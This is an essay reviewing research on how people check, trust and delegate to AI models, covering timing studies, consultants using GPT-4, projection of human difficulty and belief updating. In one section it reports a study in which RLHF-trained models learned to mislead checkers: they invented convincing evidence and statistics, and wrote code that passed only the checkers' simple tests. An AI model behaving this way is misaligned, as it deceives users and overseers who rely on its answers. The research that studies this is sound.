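The argument comes from Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, who timed people on 24 everyday tasks, some working alone and others with GPT-4o. One task gave an argument about rain, sun and a rainbow and asked for a similar one about water in a pot on a stove. The answer needs three short sentences: "If there is water in the pot and the pot is on the stove, the water gets heated. The water is not heated. So either there is no water in the pot or the pot is not on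 the stove." People took nearly two minutes longer with GPT-4o than alone, because its answers tended to be long and hard to follow. After the answer arrived, they spent 114 seconds longer than they had spent prompting, though that time included writing their own answer as well as reading the model's.

Anyone who can do a task can check an answer by doing the task again, so checking should rarely take much longer than doing. But this makes delegation pointless for easy tasks. Suppose a task takes a person D minutes, writing the prompt takes P minutes and checking the answer takes C minutes. The model is wrong a share *e* of the time, the check catches every error, and the person then does the task unaided. Delegating saves time only if

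P + C + eD < D

A hard anagram might take 10 minutes to solve unaided, and half a minute each to prompt the model and check its answer. Even if the model is wrong half the time and the user then has to solve the anagram, delegating takes 6 minutes on average, which saves 4. For a sum that takes 20 seconds to do, 15 seconds to type into a chat window and 20 seconds to check, delegating loses time even if the model is never wrong, unless the user skips the check.

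These times are invented, but Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern. On the easier versions of their tasks, people with GPT-4o were no faster than people working alone, while on the harder versions they saved 26 seconds on average. Using the model did reduce reported effort, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. People who hand over an easy task to save effort seem unlikely to put that effort into checking.

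People may also feel less able to check an AI's answer than to solve the problem themselves. In a small pilot reported in *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), all 23 participants said they could solve the simple problems on their own, but only 86% of those who answered the next question felt able to verify an AI's answer. For the most complex problems, the figures were 64% and 59%. These are self-assessments from very few people, so they are weak evidence of how well anyone would have checked.

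### Consultants who could solve the problem unaided

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes a 2023 experiment in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) did worse with GPT-4 than without it on a problem outside its abilities, even though they had the skills to check its answers. The researchers worked with BCG staff to design tasks inside and outside GPT-4's abilities that were meant to be comparably complex and realistic. The tasks inside its abilities included proposing at least ten ideas for a shoe for a neglected market and writing the press release. For the problem outside its abilities, consultants had to identify which of a fictional company's brands had the most potential for growth.

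The designers based the outside problem on the kind of business case that BCG uses in job interviews, and after several attempts settled on one that GPT-4 would get wrong. The spreadsheet of brand data looked complete, but details in a set of interview notes pointed to a different conclusion. GPT-4 recommended the wrong brand even though it also had the interview notes.

The claim that the two halves were equally difficult rests on the designers' judgement. It would be hard to test, because graders scored the shoe tasks for quality, while the brand problem had one right answer. The brand problem was quite easy for these consultants if judged by failure rate, since 84% of those without GPT-4 solved it.

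Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it, averaged over the two groups that had it. If the groups were alike to begin with, at least 15% of the consultants who would have found the right brand on their own missed it with GPT-4, and at least 29% missed it with both GPT-4 and the lesson in prompting.

These consultants had the interview notes, so they could check GPT-4's advice by doing the analysis themselves, which most of their colleagues without GPT-4 managed within the hour. They finished 18% sooner than those colleagues, or 30% sooner if they had also been given the lesson. MIT Sloan quotes the lead researcher, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, as saying that people would "kind of switch off their brains".

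The lesson may have done harm by teaching consultants to paste in GPT-4's text, a habit that usually helps. On the shoe tasks, the lesson led them to paste in more of it, and those who pasted more got better scores.

A second reader would also have had trouble catching the error. Graders scored the written recommendations from 1 to 10 and gave consultants with GPT-4 higher marks than those without it, even among those who chose the wrong brand. A manager who judged the memos by how well they read would have trusted a wrong recommendation more if it came from a GPT-4 user.

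### Training a model on people's approval

Developers train models on people's judgements of answers, so errors that checkers miss can affect the next model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's ratings, and several of Zhou and colleagues' models had undergone it. A program that imitates human raters gives most of the scores, because asking people every time would cost too much.

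The researchers trained small open models, each with 7 billion parameters, on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a set problem. Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes to check each reading answer. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to check each program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

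On the reading questions, the researchers used two systems that imitated human raters, one trained on people's judgements of this kind of question and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. After the language models were trained with these raters, people approved of the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were barely more likely to be correct.

| Task and source of the training signal | Wrong answers that checkers accepted, before and after | Checkers' verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
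|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on the same kind of question | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The figures for accepted wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare the same questions. With one of the reading models, checkers ended up doing worse than chance.

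The wrong answers had become harder to recognise, and the checkers were not making less effort. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions for both models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The untrained reading model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, or invented evidence that made no sense. The trained model kept its argument consistent and invented better evidence. In one case it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the checker wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct.

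In one pair of programs, the one that looked correct to its checker was worse. The trained model's program passed every test its checker wrote, but only 26.8% of the full set of tests that came with the problem. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, though it had a bug that a checker could easily find. The trained models also wrote more tangled code, which made students more likely to run a few tests instead of reading it.

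The programming result is less surprising than the reading result, because Wen and colleagues trained the model to pass roughly the check that people would apply. In a pilot, students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. The reading result is stronger evidence, because the training signal there came from ordinary human judgements. As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less.

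The time limit accounts for some of the missed errors. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need around 15 minutes to read, so in three minutes a checker could only look for the relevant part. The study's correct answers came from panels of three to five people with no time limit. An answer that is hard to check in three minutes may be easy to check in twenty, but most chatbot users probably spend less than three minutes checking.

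Zhou and colleagues proposed training models to avoid the errors that people miss. Wen and colleagues' experiment suggests that this works only if someone identifies which of the answers people accept are wrong. Training on people's approval alone would reward the missed errors along with the right answers.

### People scoring their own work with an AI

In daily use, the person who asked for an answer is often the one who checks it. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, had people solve logical reasoning problems from the US Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT-4o, then asked how well they thought they had done. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), which summarises the two experiments, reports 246 and 452 participants. In the first experiment, people with the AI scored about 3 points above the usual score for people without it, but overestimated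 their own scores by about 4 points.

Each question was worth one point, so a person who expected 4 points more than they got must have counted at least four wrong answers as right. The average participant therefore missed several errors in a single short test. Participants had a reason to be careful, because the researchers promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment (Aalto University, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*).

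Some of this overestimation would probably have occurred without the AI, since people often misjudge their own test scores. The weakest performers usually overrate themselves the most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. Among the AI users, Fernandes and colleagues found about the same overconfidence at every level of performance. A plausible reason is that people who read a fluent solution to a logic problem don't experience the struggle that would otherwise warn them they might be wrong.

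### Experts, large errors and confident prose

Nobody appears to have repeated Zhou and colleagues' second survey with models from 2025 or 2026. Later studies measure detection in other ways, and one sorts errors by size. *EduPanel* (2026) is an AI system that rates teaching videos. Its developers planted errors in some of its ratings and asked experts how much they agreed with each rating.

| Size of the planted error | Share that experts caught |
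|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |
| All planted errors | 44% |

The experts also objected to 10% of the ratings that were right. If 20 of every 100 ratings were wrong and an expert objected at these rates, the expert would throw out about 9 wrong ratings and 8 right ones. Of the 83 left, 11 would be wrong, so the check would cut the error rate from 20% to about 13%.

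Experts also did not always act on the errors they caught. They could change their own ratings after seeing the AI's, and they changed 17% of them where the AI was right and 21% where it was wrong. Their agreement scores separated good AI ratings from bad ones much better than their revisions did.

If Engadget's range is a fair summary, experts on teaching missed more errors than the mostly untrained participants in Zhou and colleagues' survey. The comparison is rough, because rating a lesson takes judgement, while a geography question has a definite answer. It does suggest that how easily an answer can be checked may matter more than the checker's expertise. Wen and colleagues did not compare checkers of different ability, but they call for such a comparison.

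Expertise probably matters most for subtle errors. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), a study of how students describe AI mistakes, flawed reasoning went unnoticed because spotting it takes knowledge of the subject. Some students blamed the models' confident and sophisticated tone. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) likewise concludes that fluent writing and citations can hide factual errors from evaluators.

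A person who rejects every model answer catches every error but gains nothing from the model, so good checking means accepting right answers as well as rejecting wrong ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore measured separately how often people agreed with an AI when it was right and how often they recovered when it was wrong. Participants answered ten law-school-test questions with an AI that was right on 60% of them, so anyone who always followed it would expect a score of six. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its probabilities, an explanation by a language model or an explanation by a human expert.

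Asking the model to check itself is quick, but the students described two ways it goes wrong. Sometimes the model repeats the error, and sometimes it apologises and gives a new answer that looks like a correction but may only be agreement with the user. A student who can't tell whether the original answer was wrong is no better able to judge the new one.

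## People predicting how ChatGPT does on school mathematics

People would need to check fewer answers if they could tell in advance which ones a model was likely to get wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people can do this, using the 414 school mathematics questions whose difficulty for humans they had measured. Some participants predicted how other people would do, and others predicted how ChatGPT would do. In another experiment, participants chose between a human and an AI for a series of tasks, and some gave the AI work that the human would have done better.

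### A theory of human projection

Dreyfuss and Raux begin with how people judge one another. They assume, as in item response theory, that a person's chance of success depends on one level of ability and one level of difficulty, and that failing an easy task is strong evidence of low ability.

Likewise, success on a hard task is strong evidence of high ability. In the simple item response formula, a test-taker with ability 2 is 5.7 times as likely as one with ability 0 to get a hard question (difficulty 3) right, but only 1.3 times as likely to get an easy one (difficulty −1) right.

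When people judge an AI, they know roughly how hard a task is for humans but much less about how hard it is for the AI. The theory assumes that they mix the two:

expected model difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual model difficulty

Here λ is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1. If 80% of people fail a question and the AI fails it 20% of the time, someone with a λ of 0.5 will treat it as one the AI fails 50% of the time.

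A reasonable person could arrive at this formula by taking human difficulty as a first guess about the AI and then adjusting it using unreliable clues. The less reliable the clues, the more weight the first guess deserves, and the higher λ should be. People can project in this sense without mistaking the AI for a person. They can also think the AI is far more able than people, because the theory puts no limit on how able users believe it to be.

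Two predictions follow. People should expect an AI to succeed less often on tasks that humans find harder. After seeing the AI attempt one task, they should also lower their expectations more if it fails an easy task than a hard one, and raise them more if it succeeds at a hard task than an easy one.

### How ChatGPT did on the questions

The questions came from tests for fourth grade, eighth grade and the last year of secondary school. In August 2023 the researchers gave them to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, leaving out any that depended on a picture. They scored only the option ChatGPT chose, not its reasoning. Many of the questions were not online, and the researchers got them directly from the test's publisher, so ChatGPT is unlikely to have seen those in training.

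ChatGPT got 82% of the questions right, while the adults who took the test got 67%. The adults' success rate fell from about 95% on the easiest tenth of the questions to 21% on the hardest tenth. ChatGPT got roughly one question in five wrong at every level of difficulty, a pattern that none of the human test-takers showed. Its fitted success rate falls by about 0.1 percentage points for each extra point of human difficulty, a slope indistinguishable from zero.

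On these questions, then, human difficulty was almost useless for deciding which of ChatGPT's answers to check.

### Predictions about people and about ChatGPT

In December 2023, 222 people predicted whether a randomly chosen participant had answered questions correctly, and 911 predicted whether ChatGPT had. Each person answered ten questions and estimated the chance that the other participant or ChatGPT had got each one right. The researchers paid for right answers and accurate predictions. They never mentioned difficulty, and they didn't mention AI to the people predicting another participant's answers.

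| | Predicting a person | Predicting ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted success | 64% | 80% |
| Average actual success | 67% | 82% |
| Predicted success on the easiest questions | about 85% | about 90% |
| Predicted success on the hardest questions | about 30% | about 65% |
| Change in predicted success per point of human difficulty | −0.67 | −0.32 |
| Change in actual success per point of human difficulty | −1 | about −0.1 |

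The −1 in the last row is true by definition, since a question's human difficulty is the percentage of people who fail it.

Participants estimated ChatGPT's average score almost correctly but misjudged how its errors were spread across easy and hard questions. They expected it to fail about one in ten of the easiest questions and about one in three of the hardest, but it failed roughly one in five of both. They were further off on the hard questions, where they underrated it. Overrating it on easy questions is more dangerous for someone deciding which answers to check, because people are least likely to check those answers and about twice as many are wrong as they expect.

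The predictions were of little use for telling which questions ChatGPT would get right. When a participant rated one question 40 points more likely to be answered correctly than another, ChatGPT's success rate differed by only about 2 points. When the predictions were about people, the difference was about 23 points. Dreyfuss and Raux also report that predictions explained 39% of the variation in human performance and 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the people predicting ChatGPT, because the human figure appears to refer to the share of test-takers who got each question right, whereas ChatGPT attempted each question once. A single right or wrong answer is much harder to predict than an average.

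### Why the slope for ChatGPT was flatter

As problems got harder, participants' predictions of ChatGPT's performance fell only half as fast as their predictions of human performance. The theory allows several explanations. The most obvious is that people project about half of human difficulty onto an AI. Another is that participants projected it fully but thought ChatGPT was very able.

The item response formula shows how this could work. As difficulty rises from −1 to 1, the success rate of someone with ability 0 falls from 73% to 27%, a drop of 46 points. For someone with ability 2, it falls from 95% to 73%, a drop of 22 points, because their success rate stays near the top of the scale for longer. A person who used the same rule for humans and ChatGPT, but rated ChatGPT as more able, would therefore produce a flatter line for ChatGPT.

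To test this, the researchers compared the 10% of participants who were most optimistic about other people, about 22 individuals, with everyone who had predicted ChatGPT. The two sets of predictions were nearly identical in level and slope, which is consistent with full projection combined with a high opinion of ChatGPT. But the test is weak. No prediction can exceed 100%, so people selected for giving high predictions will tend to give flat ones too, whatever their reasoning. Dreyfuss and Raux call their measure crude and conclude only that beliefs about ability account for some of the difference.

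The slope of −0.32 therefore shows that participants expected ChatGPT's errors to follow human difficulty much more closely than they actually did. It doesn't measure how strongly people project human difficulty onto ChatGPT, or prove that they were thinking about humans at all. Someone might expect ChatGPT to struggle with calculus for another reason, such as less training text on the subject.

### Changing a prediction after one answer

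To test the theory's other prediction, about learning, participants first estimated the chance that a person or ChatGPT would answer one of the hardest questions correctly. They then saw how that person or ChatGPT had done on a different question, either very easy or very hard, and estimated again. In the final sample, 231 participants judged a person and 830 judged ChatGPT.

| Comparison | Extra movement in predictions about a person | Extra movement in predictions about ChatGPT |
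|---|---|---|
| Success on a hard question instead of an easy one | about 16 points more of a rise | about 13 points more of a rise |
| Failure on an easy question instead of a hard one | about 11 points more of a fall | about 5 points more of a fall |

These figures are the estimated effect of each point of difficulty multiplied by the gap in difficulty between the easy and hard questions. All four effects were statistically significant and in the direction the theory predicts.

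The result for successes is larger but less informative. Participants always made estimates about a hard question, so a success on another hard question could have raised their estimates simply because the two questions were alike, without any belief about general ability. Similarity cannot explain the result for failures, because failing an easy question lowered expectations more than failing a hard one, even though the hard one was more like the question being predicted. Failures are therefore the cleaner test of the theory, and for ChatGPT the difference between easy and hard failures was small.

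*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), an earlier experiment that also used item response theory, independently supports this. It reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be closely linked even after seeing evidence to the contrary, and that they did not form a full picture of its strengths and weaknesses.

People may project their own choices onto AI, as well as their sense of difficulty. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted which options an AI would choose in decision problems. They expected the AI to share their own choices about as much as they expected other people to, though slightly less on most problems. Their average predictions were considerably more accurate for people than for the AI.

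### Choosing between a human and an AI

The researchers also ran a delegation experiment to test whether mistaken beliefs change what people do. Participants faced 60 choices between a human and an AI. The human succeeded on 78% of the easy tasks and 23% of the hard ones, and the AI succeeded on 66% of each.

With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, there are four ways to divide the work.

| Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Overall success |
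|---|---|---|
| Human | AI | 72% |
| AI | AI | 66% |
| Human | Human | 50.5% |
| AI | Human | 44.5% |

In this experiment, the best policy is for the human to do the easy tasks and the AI to do the hard ones. Compared with this policy, someone who gives the AI every task loses 6 percentage points, or between three and four successes in 60 tasks. Someone who never uses the AI loses more than 21 points.

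### Why projection leads to all or nothing

Dreyfuss and Raux prove that someone who projects fully will never settle on the best division of work in a case like this. They use Berk–Nash equilibrium, a situation in which a person's choice is the best one given their beliefs, and their beliefs match the results they see most closely among the explanations they are willing to consider. A person who projects will consider only explanations in which the AI has a single ability that works as it does in people.

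If we set the human's ability at 0 in the item response formula, the experiment's success rates of 78% on the easy tasks and 23% on the hard ones correspond to difficulties of −1.27 and 1.21.

Suppose a user starts with the best division of tasks, giving the AI only the hard ones. The AI gets 66% of them right. A person would need an ability of about 1.87 to do as well. Someone with that ability would get 96% of the easy tasks right, far more than the human's 78%, so the user gives the AI the easy tasks too.

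The AI then succeeds on 66% of the easy tasks too. No single ability can produce 66% on both kinds of task, but the closest fit is about 0.90, which implies 90% on easy tasks and 42% on hard ones. Both rates are better than the human's record, so the user sees no reason to change back. They also average 66%, the AI's overall score, so a user who looks only at the total will not find the mistake.

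Projection can also stop people from using an AI that would help them. Suppose an earlier AI succeeds on 66% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. It is better than the human on the hard tasks, and using it only for those would raise overall success from 50.5% to 54%. A user who tries it only on hard tasks will conclude that it is more able than the human and give it every task. After seeing its results on both kinds of task, the user will infer that it is slightly less able than the human and stop using it, and so will see no new results that could correct that belief.

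Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that, as an AI improves over time, it is best to use it for nothing at first, then for some tasks, and eventually for all of them. They also conclude that people who project human difficulty onto the AI will start using it too late and then hand over too much.

In the simple formula, however, projection does less harm than this may suggest. A user who has tried the AI on everything, with equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, will keep it only if its total score is higher than the human's. Such a user makes the better choice between using the AI for everything and not using it at all, and loses only the gain from dividing the work between human and AI. The greater risk is to people who form a low opinion of an AI and never try it.

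### Describing the AI as a black box

If people project because they think of an AI the way they think of a person, describing it in less human terms should weaken the effect. In one comparison of two groups, Dreyfuss and Raux found that describing the AI as a black box cut the share of participants who gave it everything from 34% to 15% and raised the share who chose the best division from 55% to 73%.

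More than half the participants found the best division even without the new description. The proof shows that nobody who projects fully could do this, so evidently many of them did not project fully. The researchers allow for this by suggesting that some people in a group may project fully while others don't project at all.

The improvement is also uncertain because each group had only 58 or 59 people. The fall in full adoption was about 11 people, and the true rise in the share making the best choice could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 35 percentage points.

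These figures come from a second sample, in which the researchers had made the difference between easy and hard tasks more noticeable. In the first sample, with 150 and 159 people, the black-box description also reduced full adoption, but it did not increase the share who made the best choice. The people who stopped giving the AI everything must have moved mostly to other policies, which all score below 66%. The description seems to make people doubt that the AI is good at everything, but doubt helps only if they can also see which tasks to do themselves. A warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" has the same weakness, since users can't tell from it where the mistakes are.

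Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that short notices about the pattern of an AI's errors might correct people's expectations. They also argue that a human-like manner, which chatbot makers cultivate because it increases trust, may increase projection. The delegation results are consistent with both ideas but do not directly test either.

### When projection is a good rule

The case that projection misleads people depends heavily on the finding that ChatGPT's errors in August 2023 did not follow how hard the questions were for people. The researchers also gave the questions to GPT-4 and Google's Bard that month. GPT-4 got roughly 95% right, which left few errors to predict. Bard got roughly 65% right, and its success rate fell by about 0.3 percentage points for each extra point of human difficulty.

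Participants had predicted almost exactly this slope for ChatGPT. Applied to Bard, the same predictions would have been too optimistic overall but about right on how much worse it did on harder questions. Whether participants misjudged the effect of difficulty therefore depended on the chatbot. Even for Bard, difficulty for humans explained only 2.3% of the variation between right and wrong answers, so it would have been a poor guide to whether any single answer was right.

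Elsewhere, models usually do fail more often on tasks that people find harder. In METR's software tasks, for example, human working time explained about 80% of the variation in models' average success. Someone who used human difficulty to predict an AI's success on those tasks would do well when comparing a long task with a short one, but poorly when comparing two of similar length.

The delegation experiment similarly depends on its success rates, which favor dividing the work between the human and the AI. Suppose the AI had succeeded on 90% of easy tasks and 42% of hard ones. Its average would still be 66%, but it would be better than the human on both, so the best choice would be to give it everything. A user who gave the easy tasks to the human and the hard ones to the AI would score only 60%.

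The alternative to projection is to judge each kind of task separately, which takes a lot of evidence. If a user tried the experiment's AI on ten easy tasks, there is a 28% chance that it would get eight or more right and look at least as good as the human. A user with dozens of kinds of task would have to repeat the trial for each. Projection lets someone draw conclusions about every task from a few results, but those conclusions are wrong where the AI's pattern of errors differs from a person's. Dreyfuss and Raux recognise this trade-off and don't take a position on whether projection is a mistake. They write that relying on what one knows about people "could be entirely rational" for a typical user, who has little information about how an AI works.

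The same rule can mislead people about each other. Dreyfuss and Raux give the example of a listener who hears a non-native speaker make basic grammatical errors and takes them as a sign of low intelligence or poor education, as they might be in a native speaker. The rule works well for native speakers, from whom the listener learned it, but badly for someone who learned the language in a different order.

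The participants may also have projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT more than an experienced user would. Fewer than a quarter of those who predicted its answers said they had ever used such a model, so the researchers first showed them short animations of it writing a cover letter, explaining wormholes and attempting a logic puzzle. Under the theory, people with so little information should rely heavily on human difficulty. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for two years has better evidence and should have a lower λ, unless they keep assuming a single ability despite what they see, as participants in the 2023 item response study did.

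Repeating the belief experiment with a current model would require harder questions, since GPT-4 already made few errors on the original ones in 2023. The closest later study, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), used diagrams instead of mathematics and planted the AI's errors, so it tests how people respond to failures on easy tasks but not how well they can predict where a real model will fail.

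## What people infer from one right or wrong answer

Dreyfuss and Raux asked people to predict answers in school mathematics. Chatbot users move between unrelated subjects, so they also have to judge what a good answer about chemistry implies about law, or about a simple sum. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 such judgements, covering 79 subjects and reasoning tasks.

The human generalization function describes how people revise their beliefs about a model after seeing it answer a question. Its inputs are that question, the model's answer, and a new question. Its output is the person's revised belief that the model will get the new question right.

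### How people's choices change a model's score

People decide what to ask a model partly from what they have already seen it do. Vafa and colleagues therefore define a model's performance in use as

performance in use = sum over all questions x of h(x) × t(x)

where h(x) is the share of question x among everything people hand to that model, and t(x) is 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if not. A more able model gets more questions right, but people may also hand it different questions.

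Their calculus example shows how this can lower a score. The model that can do only arithmetic gets 100% of its answers right, because its user gives it only arithmetic problems. The model that can also do multivariable but not single-variable calculus gets only 67% right if its user trusts it with equal numbers of all three kinds of problem.

Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal, in which the better model scores lower, is possible whenever one model is at least as good as another on every question, the better one makes at least one error, and the weaker one gets at least one question right. In their proof, people ask the better model only a question it fails and the weaker model only a question it can answer, so the models score 0% and 100%. No real user would choose so badly, so the proof doesn't show that a reversal is likely.

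The percentage of handed-over questions that a model answers correctly also leaves out how many problems it solved. Suppose each user has ten problems of each kind, thirty in all. The first user gets ten right answers and still has twenty problems to solve. The second gets twenty right answers and ten wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two models are equally useful. The more able model is the worse choice only if a wrong answer does more harm than that.

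### Most answers change nobody's belief

Vafa and colleagues recruited participants on Prolific and gave each of them 15 pairs of questions, drawn from 16,347 benchmark questions. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer the first question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered the second question and could revise their estimate.

In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most people gave the same estimate before and after. Someone who learns that a model got a question about a television sitcom right has little reason to change their mind about its arithmetic. To find more pairs that would change beliefs, the researchers ran the main survey in seven stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would do so, and drew most of the next stage's pairs from the tenth it ranked most likely. The final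 data therefore contain far more changes of belief than random pairs would produce.

The researchers then used BERT to predict reactions to 10,000 random pairs. The average predicted chance that a person would revise their belief was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one.

One reason may be that people expect a model to be right, so an error surprises them more. Suppose someone gives the model a 70% chance of being right, and holds that belief as firmly as if they had seen it get seven of ten answers right. By Bayes' rule, a right answer should raise the estimate to 73% (8 out of 11), and a wrong answer should lower it to 64% (7 out of 11). The rise is small enough that many people would leave their estimate at 70%.

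Difficulty also mattered in some cases. BERT predicted that a right answer to a basic colour question would rarely change people's beliefs about a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer would do so more often. One participant explained a change of belief with "The LLM had a problem with an easy question". Human projection would lead us to expect this, but Vafa and colleagues warn that such patterns don't hold for every pair.

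### How predictable the changes are

BERT predicted changes of belief fairly well, with an AUC of 0.81. This means that if we pick one random pair of questions that changed people's beliefs and one that did not, BERT gives the first pair the higher score about 81% of the time. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Knowing only whether the model's answer was right | 0.60 |
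| Also knowing whether both questions came from the same subject | 0.69 |
| BERT, trained on the survey | 0.81 |
| Llama-2 with 13 billion parameters, trained on the survey | 0.79 |
| GPT-4, shown ten examples | 0.64 |

The gap between the first and third rows shows that people's inferences depend on what the questions are about, consistently enough for a program to learn the pattern.

The figure of 0.81 is probably too high for ordinary pairs. The 492 test pairs came from the 1% that BERT had earlier predicted were most likely to change beliefs and the 1% it had predicted were least likely, and these are easier to tell apart. Vafa and colleagues also suggest that larger models may have lost some of the information needed to predict people's reactions. The table is weak evidence for this, because GPT-4 was given ten examples while BERT was trained on more than 18,000.

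### Scoring beliefs at different levels of caution

To test whether people's beliefs match what models can do, Vafa and colleagues gave points for each question. If a person believes with probability b that the model will be right, the points are

b, if the model is right

α × (1 − b), if the model is wrong

Vafa and colleagues add up the points and divide by the highest possible total, so the best score is 1. The weight α sets how much an error counts relative to a right answer. A person should give the model a question only when b is at least α / (1 + α), which they call the deployment threshold. It is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99.

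Suppose a person gives a model an 80% chance of answering each of two questions correctly, and it gets one right and one wrong. At the 50% threshold the score is (0.8 + 0.2) / 2, or 0.50. At the 99% threshold it is (0.8 + 99 × 0.2) / 100, or about 0.21, because the unexpected error gets nearly all the weight.

The researchers scored eight models, four of which appear below. The other four fell within the same range at every threshold.

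| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion parameters | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion parameters | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 ranked first at the 50% and 90% thresholds and last at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, and that more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them when mistakes have serious consequences.

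At the 99% threshold, all eight models score between 0.379 and 0.392, a spread of about one percentage point. The score at that threshold is close to the average chance people gave of a wrong answer on questions the model then failed. A score of 0.38 means they gave those questions roughly a 62% chance of a right answer.

The researchers simulated the beliefs for 500 sampled pairs instead of asking people about these particular questions. They used BERT to predict whether a belief would change and the survey averages to set its final value. Each simulated belief was based on a single observed answer, whereas real users see many.

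The score itself can also rank a better model last even when people's beliefs are correct on average. Suppose a strong model gets 80% of questions right and people give it an 80% chance on every one, while a weak model gets 40% right and people give it 40%. At the 50% threshold, the strong model scores 0.68 and the weak one 0.52. At the 99% threshold, the strong model scores about 0.22 and the weak one about 0.60, even though people overrated neither model and no one who needed 99% confidence would have used either.

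GPT-4's last place is therefore weak evidence that people would be worse off using it for risky work. A more direct test would count errors only on questions where people's confidence was above the threshold.

The survey did include cases of false confidence. Participants who saw Llama-2 correctly say what Hume thought morality was based on became more confident that it could answer a question about two short stories. Llama-2 then failed to identify which narrator had done something clearly wrong, the one who stabbed a man or the one who took away his son's games for skipping school. In another case, the model tracked who was playing which position in a football match, then failed an almost identical problem. Vafa and colleagues picked these examples, so the examples don't show how often such failures occur.

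### The same inference applied to people

In a small follow-up test, Vafa and colleagues compared inferences about models with inferences about people. They collected answers to high school chemistry questions and logic puzzles from language models and from 15 people. Other participants saw one answer and predicted the next, without knowing whether a person or an AI had given it.

Participants' confident predictions, of both right and wrong answers, came true more often for people than for the models. Participants didn't know whether they were judging a person or an AI, so they could not have used a different rule for each, and the rule they used fitted people better. The test covered only two topics and had 15 people answering, so it can't establish how general this is.

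### One ability or several

People also have general beliefs about how an AI's skills are related. In the experiment in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, 203 people answered sixteen sets of twelve trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either an AI or another person. Two-thirds of the participants then saw the true scores.

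Participants who got no feedback expected the AI to beat them by an average of 3.0 questions out of twelve, and another person to beat them by 0.8. Those who got feedback adjusted quickly over the first four to six sets, then more slowly. After all sixteen sets, they still rated a high-scoring AI about 0.6 questions above an equally accurate person.

Participants did learn that the AI was better at some topics than others. An item response theory model that gave the AI a separate ability for each topic matched their estimates better than one with a single ability. But they expected the four abilities to be much more strongly correlated in an AI than in a person. The scores did not justify this difference, because the researchers had chosen AI systems whose accuracy in each topic was similar to that of the people in the comparison.

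Participants who watched a low-scoring AI showed the effect most clearly. After the first round, they lowered their estimates for all four topics by similar amounts, even though they had been underrating the AI in mathematics and video games. Their estimates were still too close together in the last round.

It is reasonable to guess at first that an AI model that is better at one task will be better at others, since a newer model is usually better than an older one at most things. People are mistaken to keep this guess after seeing scores that contradict it.

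### Beliefs carried from one task to the next

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested whether people judge an AI afresh when they give it a new kind of work. They had 240 people use one simulated assistant for three tasks in varying order. The assistant was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants chose whether to use the AI, learned whether it was right and estimated its chance of being right next time.

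Participants who finished a task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next one about 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as an error because they had set the accuracy of each task separately. Outside the laboratory, a little carry-over may be sensible, since it is reasonable to expect abilities to be related. But an excellent summary can still make a user trust the same chatbot's travel plans more.

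Within each task, participants moved their estimates in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. In the earlier example, a wrong answer should lower an estimate from 70% to 64%, but the average participant would have lowered it only to about 67%.

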